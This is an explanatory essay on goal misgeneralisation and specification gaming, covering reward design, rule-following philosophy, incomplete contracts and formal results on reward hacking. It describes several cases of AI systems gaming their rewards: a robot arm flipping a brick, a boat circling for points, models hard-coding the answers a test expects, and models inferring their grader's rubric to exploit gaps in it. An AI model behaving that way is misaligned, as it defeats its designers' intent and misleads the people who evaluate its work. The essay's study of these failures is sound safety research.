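# Can more explicit reward specifications prevent goal misgeneralisation in learned systems?

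## Two ways a trained system can end up with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Researchers usually contrast it with specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed specification without doing what its designers wanted. Because the two failures have different causes, a remedy for one may have no effect on the other. One natural remedy is to be more explicit, by adding terms to the reward, writing instructions that the system reads, or training it on rules and the reasons for them.

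### Agents, rewards and training

A machine-learning system starts out as a statistical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually adjusting those numbers to improve a score chosen by a human operator. If the task is to find the tiles of a picture puzzle that contain a traffic light, the score can be the share of tiles the model gets right. Nobody specifies what a traffic light is, and the model ends up with whatever parameters did well on the examples used in training.

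Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to systems that act. Such a system, called an agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action, observes what has changed and picks again. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, and in current systems the parameters of a neural network encode this rule. The reward function is a separate rule, supplied by the designers, that assigns a number to each combination of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. Training puts the agent through the task many times and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward function therefore shapes the policy through the numbers it returns in the situations the agent encounters during training.

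Deployment follows training and is when the developers put the finished system to use. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume a clean break between the two phases to keep their argument simple, and most writing on the subject does the same. The break matters because the policy has to act in situations after training that training did not include.

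Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, then go through a stage of tuning with scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 by training it further on this narrower set of data. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single number, such that the difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first to the second. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

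The reward function here is itself a trained network. It stands in for the labellers, who stand in for the researchers who wrote their instructions. It reproduces the labellers' preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose rankings were not used in training, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

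*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) classifies the possible failures using three objectives from a 2018 essay by Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team. The ideal objective (the "wishes") is the hypothetical description of good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective (the "blueprint") is the one they use to build the system. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system actually does.

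Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug to reach its new place within a certain time, without the mug or anything else being broken. They might specify this with a formula that encourages the robot to keep a certain distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The robot's behaviour in a real kitchen may match neither the formula nor what the designers wanted.

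Specification gaming occurs when the specified objective differs from what the designers want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a robot arm rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face flips the block over. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the specified objective is right, but the system learns a different goal that also earned reward during training. The literature often calls the first kind of failure outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

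The line between the two gaps is less firm than the scheme suggests, because it depends on what "specification" means. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, so a set of training situations too narrow to teach the right lesson is already a flaw in the specification. Much of what Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation would then count as a specification failure. Shah and colleagues avoid this by limiting the specification to the scoring function. A workable test is whether the score rated behaviour correctly in the situations that training contained. If it did, and the system still pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, the fault lies in how the system generalised.

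### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues begin their formal account with the fact that two settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on the model's inductive biases, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Goal misgeneralisation is a special case of finding a bad setting, and it has three conditions, all of which concern the new situation.

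For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, the system must have the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching the task from scratch. The system's behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, with no further tuning. Finally, the behaviour must be consistent with some other goal, which excludes systems that merely break down or act aimlessly. The learned goal is a description of behaviour, so none of these conditions requires a goal to exist inside the system or the system to want anything.

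An invented example, which needs no neural network, shows how a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. An assistant books flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, using weights chosen to reproduce her past choices. Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Offered a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7, a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8, she takes the non-stop one, since the three score −10, −12 and −13. Suppose the assistant has instead settled on +1, −5 and +2, the weights of somebody who enjoys expensive night flights. It scores the same three flights at 9, 1 and 3 and makes the same choice. It also matches Alice's choice in the other training example, but on a new list of flights it books the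 one she would like least.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the same failure in terms of goal-directedness. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of devices that run a fixed policy. In the paper's best-known example, a game-playing agent runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin it should collect. Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal, and they extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They also do not require a clean break between training and deployment. For an agent that never stops learning, they count everything it has experienced so far as training and whatever it does next as the test.

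### The agent that followed the wrong partner

Their main example is an agent from earlier DeepMind research on cultural transmission, the learning of skills by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit a set of coloured spheres in the correct order. The order changes each round, and the agent does not know it at the start. The agent gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, it is often accompanied by an expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order and leaves at a random point in the round. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone, which is a good way to do the task.

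The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering skilfully round the obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, and scored far below a random policy. Standing still or wandering about would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

The case is strong partly because the agent observed its past rewards, so it always had information that something was going wrong. The reward function also counted only the agent's own visits to spheres and did not reward following a partner. Training included an extra exercise in predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner easier to follow, but this did not reward following either. In a companion post, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say they did not design this behaviour. That matters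 because researchers built many of the other known examples on purpose, and such examples give little idea of how common the failure is.

By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This too is a failure to generalise, but no goal describes the agent's behaviour, so it counts as a failure of capability. The agent also loses much less reward, because it does not keep collecting penalties while stuck.

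The difference matters in practice, as Ngo and colleagues show with an agent that plans ahead. Such an agent might use one learned model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to predict the reward for each outcome. Improving its predictions of outcomes would normally make it less likely to fail through incompetence. If its reward predictions are biased, however, the same improvement makes it better at reaching the wrong outcome. More training of the usual kind, or a larger network, will therefore not always fix the problem and may make it worse.

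### A hard case: advice on shoplifting

In the spheres environment, the rewards are simple and the researchers know all of them. Language models are less clear-cut. OpenAI meant InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it produced a long paragraph of practical advice. The answer was competent but plainly not harmless, and it is not obvious which of the two failures produced it.

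Shah and colleagues offer it only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. They speculate that the model saw few harmful questions and many innocent ones in fine-tuning. On innocent questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour. The first is then a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but departs from it elsewhere.

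OpenAI's own account contains evidence for a more mundane explanation. Ouyang and colleagues report that they told the contractors labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". The developers therefore knew that the training specification differed from what they wanted. They say that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later, and that they allowed the model to produce harmful outputs when a user requested them. If labellers following those instructions would have ranked the shoplifting advice above a refusal, the model did what its reward function favoured, and the fault was in the specification.

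Which explanation is correct depends on how the labellers would have scored a polite refusal to the same question, a comparison they may never have made. If they would have preferred the refusal, the feedback was correct and the model generalised it badly, but if they would have preferred the advice, the feedback itself was wrong.

The labellers might also have disagreed. Shah and colleagues report that one InstructGPT author, in private correspondence, could only guess that rewards for such answers were "probably quite noisy", with some labellers for the harmful answer and some against. If four labellers in five had preferred the refusal, a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have scored it higher by the logarithm of 4, about 1.4. If they had split evenly, it would have scored the two answers equally. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so it would be hard to tell from the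 records which split was closer to the truth. If the reward model had been trained on few refusals, its score for a refusal was also an extrapolation, and could have been wrong even where the labellers would have been right.

On balance, the labelling instructions make a flawed specification the more likely explanation, but they do not settle the matter, and Shah and colleagues leave it open. This uncertainty matters for any attempt to fix the problem. A developer in 2022 who wanted to stop the shoplifting advice could have told the labellers to put harmlessness first, added a penalty for harmful answers, or written an instruction for the model itself. Each of these states the intent more fully. But a fuller statement changes the specification, and the agent among the spheres learned the wrong goal even though its reward function had no flaw to correct. Can a fuller statement of intent close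 the gap between what designers want and what they specify, or the gap between what they specify and what the system learns?

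## What makes a specification explicit, and to whom

Designers can make a specification more explicit by stating more of what they care about, getting more of it right, covering more situations or writing it more precisely. People tend to treat these as the same thing, and to assume that everything the designers write down reaches the system, though often very little of it does.

### Explicit, correct, complete and formal

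A specification is explicit about something if it states it directly, so nobody has to infer it. It is correct if it rates behaviour as the designers would in the situations it covers. It is complete if it rates behaviour in every situation the system might meet, and formal if a machine can compute the rating without interpreting ordinary language.

Suppose a shop wants a language model to handle refund requests by chat. Its unwritten policy is to refund faulty goods bought in the past month. The manager writes a memo saying that customers can return faulty goods for a refund within a week of purchase, because the shop wants them to come again. The memo is explicit about the rule and the reason, but the time limit is wrong, gifts are left out, and readers must already know what "faulty" means.

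The manager could instead hand over notes on ten past decisions that the shop still considers correct, but these state no rule and cover only ten cases. The instruction "Do whatever Bob at the till would do" is complete, since Bob always makes some decision, but it doesn't state what matters to the shop, and Bob gives a refund to anyone who shouts. A programmer could write a line of code that awards one point for every refund on goods under £20 and none for a refusal. This rule is formal, but it is wrong, ignores whether the goods are faulty, and gives no score for goods costing £20 or more.

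So a more explicit specification can be worse, as the memo is worse than the ten decisions on the time limit. A formal specification can also be correct in training but leave much unstated. The reward function for the agent among the coloured spheres scored every visit correctly but did not specify whom the agent should follow.

### Five ways to add a statement

Suppose the shop now wants to add a requirement that customers should not get a refund merely because they insist. Its developers can do this in at least five ways, each of which gives the learner something different.

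They can add a term to the reward function that subtracts a point whenever the assistant refunds goods with no recorded fault. Or they can set a constraint, for instance that such refunds stay below 1% of conversations, and raise the penalty during training until the limit holds. Either way, what reaches the learner is a number. The simplest update rule in reinforcement learning shows how little that is:

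new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, and α is a small step size. π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigned to action a, which it took in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. R is the reward, which appears once, as a multiplier. If an answer earns 3 points for a satisfied customer and loses 1 for an unjustified refund, R is 2. A reward function with a single term worth 2 points would have changed the weights in the same way. A term that no answer triggers in training has no effect on the weights, however clear it is to the programmer. Practical methods refine this rule, but the reward plays the same role in them.

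The developers can also write a rubric in ordinary language and give it to a second model, the judge, which uses it to score the assistant's answers. The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes this kind of feedback as the basis of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models with written principles. The judge can apply words like "insist" to conversations that no programmer would have thought to list, but the learner still receives only the score, not the rubric. Caputo points out that developers then have two models to align, and oversee one of them only through the other.

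An instruction in the system's input is the clearest example of words reaching the learner. The developers put the sentence about insistent customers at the top of every conversation, where it affects how the system calculates each answer. The weights do not change, so deleting the sentence removes its effect. Users do something similar when they put a few worked examples before a question.

Developers can also convey the policy through training text, which may be the memo itself, discussions of it, or sample conversations that follow it. The model processes each text once or a few times, and training adjusts its weights to make the words of that text more probable. This change may make the model able to recite the policy, disposed to act on it, or both, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

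Finally, the developers can leave the reward function alone and add situations to the training. If insistent customers in the existing data nearly always had broken goods, "refund people who insist" is a good proxy for the shop's policy. The developers can add insistent customers with sound goods and quiet customers with broken goods. These are distinguishing situations, where pursuing the proxy scores worse. The learner receives the new inputs and their scores, which change its weights. The developers don't have to mention insistence anywhere, and the new cases show their intent only to someone who knows why they chose them.

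### Reward as signal or message

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that it is wrong to describe a reward function, as people often do, as telling the system what its designers want. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is then processing rubbish, bins and the movements of its arm, so on his account the button press makes that processing more likely to steer the robot in future. The processing need not involve the button at all. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no history of being steered by thoughts of button presses, and no particular reason to start.

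Turner argued that favouring policies that score highly need not produce policies that aim at a high score, because training favours anything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the target in some environment is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He added that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly pursue it for its own sake. His argument is close to a description of goal misgeneralisation. It removes the reason to expect that a system will pursue its reward, and also any assurance that it will pursue the goal the reward was meant to specify.

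Turner's claim concerned methods like the update rule above, and its scope is disputed. A question on the LessWrong forum, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites an objection by the pseudonymous writer gwern that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do have reward as their target. The objection is most persuasive for systems that search through possible plans and pick the one with the highest predicted reward. These systems use the reward prediction in every decision, as does the planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe.

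Unlike a robot trained from random weights, which starts with no concept of reward for training to strengthen, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore calculate how an answer will score from the start, a point Turner has since accepted. Some recent models mention scores and graders in the reasoning they write before answering. These remarks are hard to interpret, because "reward" may be shorthand for doing the job well, or a phrase picked up from texts about AI. A model that hard-codes the answers a software test expects has gamed its specification, but this does not show that it pursues the score for its own sake.

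A system that reasons about its grader can learn about the rubric indirectly. It never sees the text, but it can guess the contents from its scores and act on that guess. A more explicit rubric probably makes the contents easier to guess. This helps if the rubric is right, but it also makes any gap easier for the system to find.

### Why no statement fixes its own application

Learners do see the words of instructions and training text, but they can still follow them in ways the teacher didn't intend. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2 and has done it correctly for numbers up to 1000. When asked to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way as before. The instruction "add 2" was explicit, correct and apparently complete.

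Philosophers have drawn an argument with three premises from such cases. The first is that anyone who learns a rule has met only finitely many applications of it, while the rule covers infinitely many. This is hard to deny, because however much arithmetic a person has done, some numbers are larger than any they have added.

The next premise is that more than one rule fits any finite set of applications. Saul Kripke's example, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is a function he calls "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

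x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 has given answers that fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. Their answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 if they have been following "plus" and 5 if they have been following "quus".

The same thing happens with words for ordinary properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines as green before some chosen time and blue thereafter. Every emerald anyone has looked at before that time is both green and grue. The two words fit the same evidence but lead to conflicting predictions for the day after. Similarly, the flight-booking assistant's wrong weights fit the choices Alice had made, but led to different predictions from the right weights in other cases.

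The remaining premise is that further explanation does not help by itself. A teacher might say that adding means counting out one heap, then another, and then counting both together. But the pupil has also applied the word "counting" only finitely many times, and a deviant reading of it gives 5 for large heaps. The sceptic's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that a general instruction is as open to misinterpretation as the expression it was meant to explain. So no finite set of statements excludes every deviant continuation. If people do go on in the same way, something other than the statements must account for it.

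Kripke's sceptic argues for a much stronger conclusion, that there is no fact about what anybody means by anything. The sceptic grants perfect memory and full access to everything in a person's mind and past behaviour, and still finds nothing that determines that the person meant plus. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys the recent answers in a large literature. Designers of learning systems do not have to settle this dispute, because they need only the more modest result that words do not fully determine how they apply.

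One answer to Kripke is that people are disposed to say 125 because of their brains and schooling. As an account of meaning, this faces two objections. Dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from "plus" only for those numbers. A disposition also determines what someone will say, but the sceptic asked what they ought to say. Neither objection should worry the shop much, because it wants an assistant that will treat "faulty" as its staff do in the requests customers actually send.

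The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein also rests on agreement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solution is that people may take a speaker to mean addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This works in a community whose members respond alike, so how much a designer has to spell out depends on the learner. The web essay *value is complex and fragile* illustrates this with a cake recipe. Human cooks don't need to be warned against adding squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas, but the list of warnings for a mind without their common sense would never end.

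Agreement "in enough cases" is still agreement in finitely many, though, and somebody who follows quus passes every test on numbers below 57. Among people, a shared biology and upbringing make such a late divergence unlikely. In a neural network, inductive bias has to make it unlikely, and nobody can assume in advance that the network's bias matches the human kind. Language models are a more hopeful case than game-playing agents, since they learn from an enormous record of how people use words. A short instruction to such a model can plausibly replace a very long list, but whether it does is an empirical question. Even a model that knows how people use a word may not be disposed to do what they want.

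### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines the opposite extreme, a device with no human dispositions. A man in a wheelchair sees his elderly mother trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, whose small time machine resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so the user enters a function that assigns each outcome a probability of being reset. Outcomes with a low reset probability become more likely to stand.

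He holds up a photograph so the device can identify his mother, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air. The Pump also has a regret button, and the function rates any future in which he presses it as very bad, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach the button.

Suppose he adds a clause against scattering the building over a wide area. His mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines a more lawyerly wish that rules out explosions, crumbling walls, and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire, but none of these clauses requires that she be alive. If the man adds that, she may survive with terrible burns. If he also requires that she be healthy, a giant purple monster may carry her out and leave her traumatised, or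 a wormhole may take her to a desert island, unhurt but cut off from everyone she knows.

Harm to others also matters to him. He would accept the family dog's death if a car hit it as it ran to alert a fireman. He would not accept the death of a bystander, and he may be unsure about a convicted murderer who dies trying to save her.

Each clause the man adds rules out one way the wish could go wrong and reveals something else he values but did not mention. Formal work on omitted values has since made this pattern precise. Yudkowsky argues that the man foresees a bad ending and forbids the event that leads to it. His wish grows into a list of verdicts on particular events, and he can't list them all. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality", which is finite but very large.

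That conclusion depends on how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. The chance that an outcome stands is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset. In an invented example, ordinary rescue has a chance of 1 in 5, and an explosion that throws her clear has a chance of 1 in a million. If the function makes the explosion a thousand times more likely than rescue to escape a reset, rescue is still 200 times more likely to be the outcome that stands. If it makes the explosion a million times more likely to escape, the explosion becomes five times more likely to stand than rescue. A badly written wish is therefore much less dangerous when the device changes the odds only a little, but it still leaves out most of what the man cares about.

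A human fireman needs no clauses, because he would never consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky agrees that wishing is unnecessary with a helper that shares all of one's standards of judgement. In a note added to the essay in 2024, he explains that his point concerns how much a system would have to value, and he rejects the common reading that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. This matters for the hope that language models need less detailed instructions. A model may be able to explain why the man would hate the explosion, but that helps him only if the same knowledge governs what the model does.

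### How contracts and courts fill the gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied how people manage with instructions that leave most things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts never come close, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some things that matter to them can't be verified by a court. The parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

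Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a stricter notion of completeness than the one in the refund example. Read literally, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 requires delivery even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten. The parties intend neither, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count the contract as incomplete even though its terms cover both cases. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every input-output pair, and there are far too many possible outputs to go through.

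More drafting will not solve this, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that it can make things worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores, the easily measured part of the job, may get less of the creative problem-solving it also wants.

Human contracts rely mostly on law and custom to fill their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker who is paid per box, under a contract that also omits vases, will walk round it. She knows that her employer could charge her for the breakage or dismiss her and that her reputation might suffer, and she would feel bad about breaking it anyway. Courts and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, and she can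 work out what it is without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the customs down as well is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment for dying patients, the worker should probably let the vase break, unless perhaps the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will bring the anger of the gods on them. They propose instead building systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and assign a penalty to those actions.

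Predicting what an employer would object to and treating that objection as a reason not to act are separate abilities, and progress on them has probably been uneven. Language models have read a great deal about broken vases and can often make the prediction. Getting them to give it weight is harder. The worker does so because of her upbringing and the threat of dismissal, but a model does so only if training taught it to. The analogy with contracts is also imperfect because the worker can read her contract and ask what it is for, while a robot trained on a reward function has only the numbers that the function returned before the vase appeared.

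Caputo draws instead on the work of judges, who apply general words to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. His example is a rule from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, "no vehicles in the park". The word "vehicles" gets its meaning from examples that let people reason by analogy to new cases, and spelling out the rule at greater length still fails when something truly new turns up. Caputo says the same of principles like "be helpful" or "be fair", which the model interprets using its existing understanding of the words. That understanding may differ from what the developers had in mind.

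Legal theorists disagree about what should guide a judge when the written rules don't settle a case. Ronald Dworkin holds that a decision must fit past cases and present the law as a whole in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein prefers to argue by analogy from particular cases on which people agree, even if they disagree about why. But any two cases are alike in some respect, and Sunstein concedes that analogy cannot supply the standard it needs for judging which similarities are relevant. As with "grue", past cases do not by themselves show which of their features should guide new ones.

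Caputo proposes combining the two. Developers would rank their principles, using the higher ones to interpret the lower ones, and attach to each a growing set of approved decisions in borderline cases. Members of the public would debate those cases and give their reasons. For the shop, this would mean keeping both the memo and the ten decisions, with a note explaining each decision. The proposal is sensible because each part supplies something the other lacks, but Caputo acknowledges that it still needs experiments. Researchers at Anthropic had already tested whether specific or general principles work better, which is a related question.

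The comparison with judges is weakest where principles and cases have to get into the model. Caputo treats fine-tuning as a counterpart of precedent. A later judge can read the facts of a precedent, its outcome and the reasons for it, and can ask which facts mattered. In reinforcement learning, the model has the request and its own answer, which correspond to the facts, and a score, which corresponds to the outcome. The reasons stay in the rubric or in the head of whoever gave the score, unless the developers also put them into the model's input or its training text.

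## Adding clauses to the reward

When a system exploits a gap in its reward function, the obvious fix is to add a term that closes it. This often works, but the new term can open another gap. One of the best-known cases of specification gaming began with terms that the designers had added to help.

### The brick and the boat

The robot arm that flipped a block comes from DeepMind's *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise described the task correctly, but the arm never learned the full task from it because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added shaping rewards, which reward progress towards a goal. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers close to the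 brick, 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 cm off the table, and still 1 for stacking it.

The additions caused failures the team had not expected. The arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way that was useless for stacking. It sometimes held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. It also flipped the brick over, because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. They had assumed that the brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm was holding it.

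Krakovna and colleagues describe the faulty reward and what a fuller one would need. In outline:

Original: reward the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm is not touching the brick.

The patched specification gives the reward only if the bottom face is high, the top face is above the bottom face, and the bottom face is aligned with the top face of the blue brick.

A flipped brick fails the patched version because its top face is underneath. But the word "aligned" is ambiguous. If it means "at the same height", a red brick resting on another object of that height passes. If it also means "directly above", the red brick can still pass for an instant before it slides off, so the designers need a clause about how long it must stay there. The patch also has no clause about force, so an arm that cracks both bricks scores as well as a careful one.

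These gaps hardly mattered in a simulation with two bricks, where each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds and the researchers could watch what happened. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The researchers also found that the original reward was enough, without the extra terms, when they started each attempt from some point in a successful one.

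The other standard case is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score, which the researchers assumed would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

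If the designers add a large bonus for finishing and the race has a time limit, the best policy is to circle until the last safe moment and then cross the line, since the points from circling still count. If they count each target only once, circling earns nothing extra, but the boat may go after every target when it should be racing.

One kind of added term avoids this problem. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Such a term attaches a number Φ to every situation, for instance the distance a boat has covered along the course, and rewards the change in that number:

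extra reward = γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. If γ is 1, a boat that goes round in a circle gains nothing overall from this term. Designers can add a term like this to a correct reward without changing which policies are best, but for the same reason it can't repair a wrong reward. It makes learning faster but adds no information about what the designers want.

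### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

The two cases don't show how much harm an omission can do in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this with a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for resources, so they can't all increase indefinitely. The person gives a robot a reward that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises that reward.

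If the robot settles in some final state, every attribute that the reward does not mention is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still score higher by lowering one of those attributes slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the minimum alone need not be harmful, because the minimum may be tolerable.

Two further conditions together guarantee harm. One is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact.) This typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or becomes harder to increase as it rises. The other is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. For any level of utility, however bad,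 full optimisation leaves the person worse off than that level if the attribute's minimum is sufficiently low.

An invented example, loosely based on theirs, shows the effect. The true value of a video site is the sum of the levels of three attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of what people watch and the well-being of users. Level s of any attribute uses 2^s units of users' attention, so each further level uses twice as much as the one before, and there are 12 units in all. The site starts with revenue and quality at 1 and well-being at 3, which uses 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 units and gives a true value of 5. The reward is revenue plus quality. As the recommendation system takes attention away from well-being and splits it between the other two, the numbers change as follows.

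| Well-being | Revenue and quality (each) | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| 0 | 2.46 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| −2 | 2.55 | 5.11 | 3.11 |
| −10 | 2.58 | 5.17 | −4.83 |

At first, optimising the incomplete reward also raises the true total, from 5 to 6. Further optimisation then does increasing damage for diminishing gains in reward, and the last quarter of a point lowers well-being by ten levels. If well-being could not fall below 1, the site would finish at 5.64, better off than when it started.

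When well-being is added to the reward, the reward equals the true total, the best allocation is 4 units for each attribute, and the system stops at a total of 6. Even a badly weighted clause helps a lot. If well-being counts for only a tenth as much as the others, the system settles at a total of about 4.2, which is below the starting point but far above the −4.83 it reaches without the clause.

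The result changes if the site also values something that nobody has written down. Suppose there is a fourth attribute, the diversity of the videos, which starts at level 2, and the budget is 16 units. The site then starts at a total of 7 and could reach 8. If the reward covers only revenue and quality, and well-being and diversity each have a minimum of −10, the total ends at about −14. Adding well-being to the reward raises the final total to about −2.8. This prevents more than half of the loss, but the site would still have done better leaving the system off.

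Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when patching can succeed. If a person can replace the reward at regular intervals, choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment, each step can bring an improvement. In the first version of the example, the person would stop the system when the total reached 6. The proof assumes that the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. It also assumes that the person can see all the attributes, but a site may have left well-being out of its reward because it's hard to measure.

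### Why a patched reward carries no guarantee

A designer might hope to do more than limit the damage, and to write a reward that is safe to pursue even if it is incomplete. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property precisely. It calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the expected written reward can never lower the expected true reward.

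Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A reward of 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Adding 1 for the bedroom fixes this. The reward still leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their true values.

Even a reward that mentions every room can be hackable. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the reward gives 1 for each. The robot then earns more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same reward would be unhackable.

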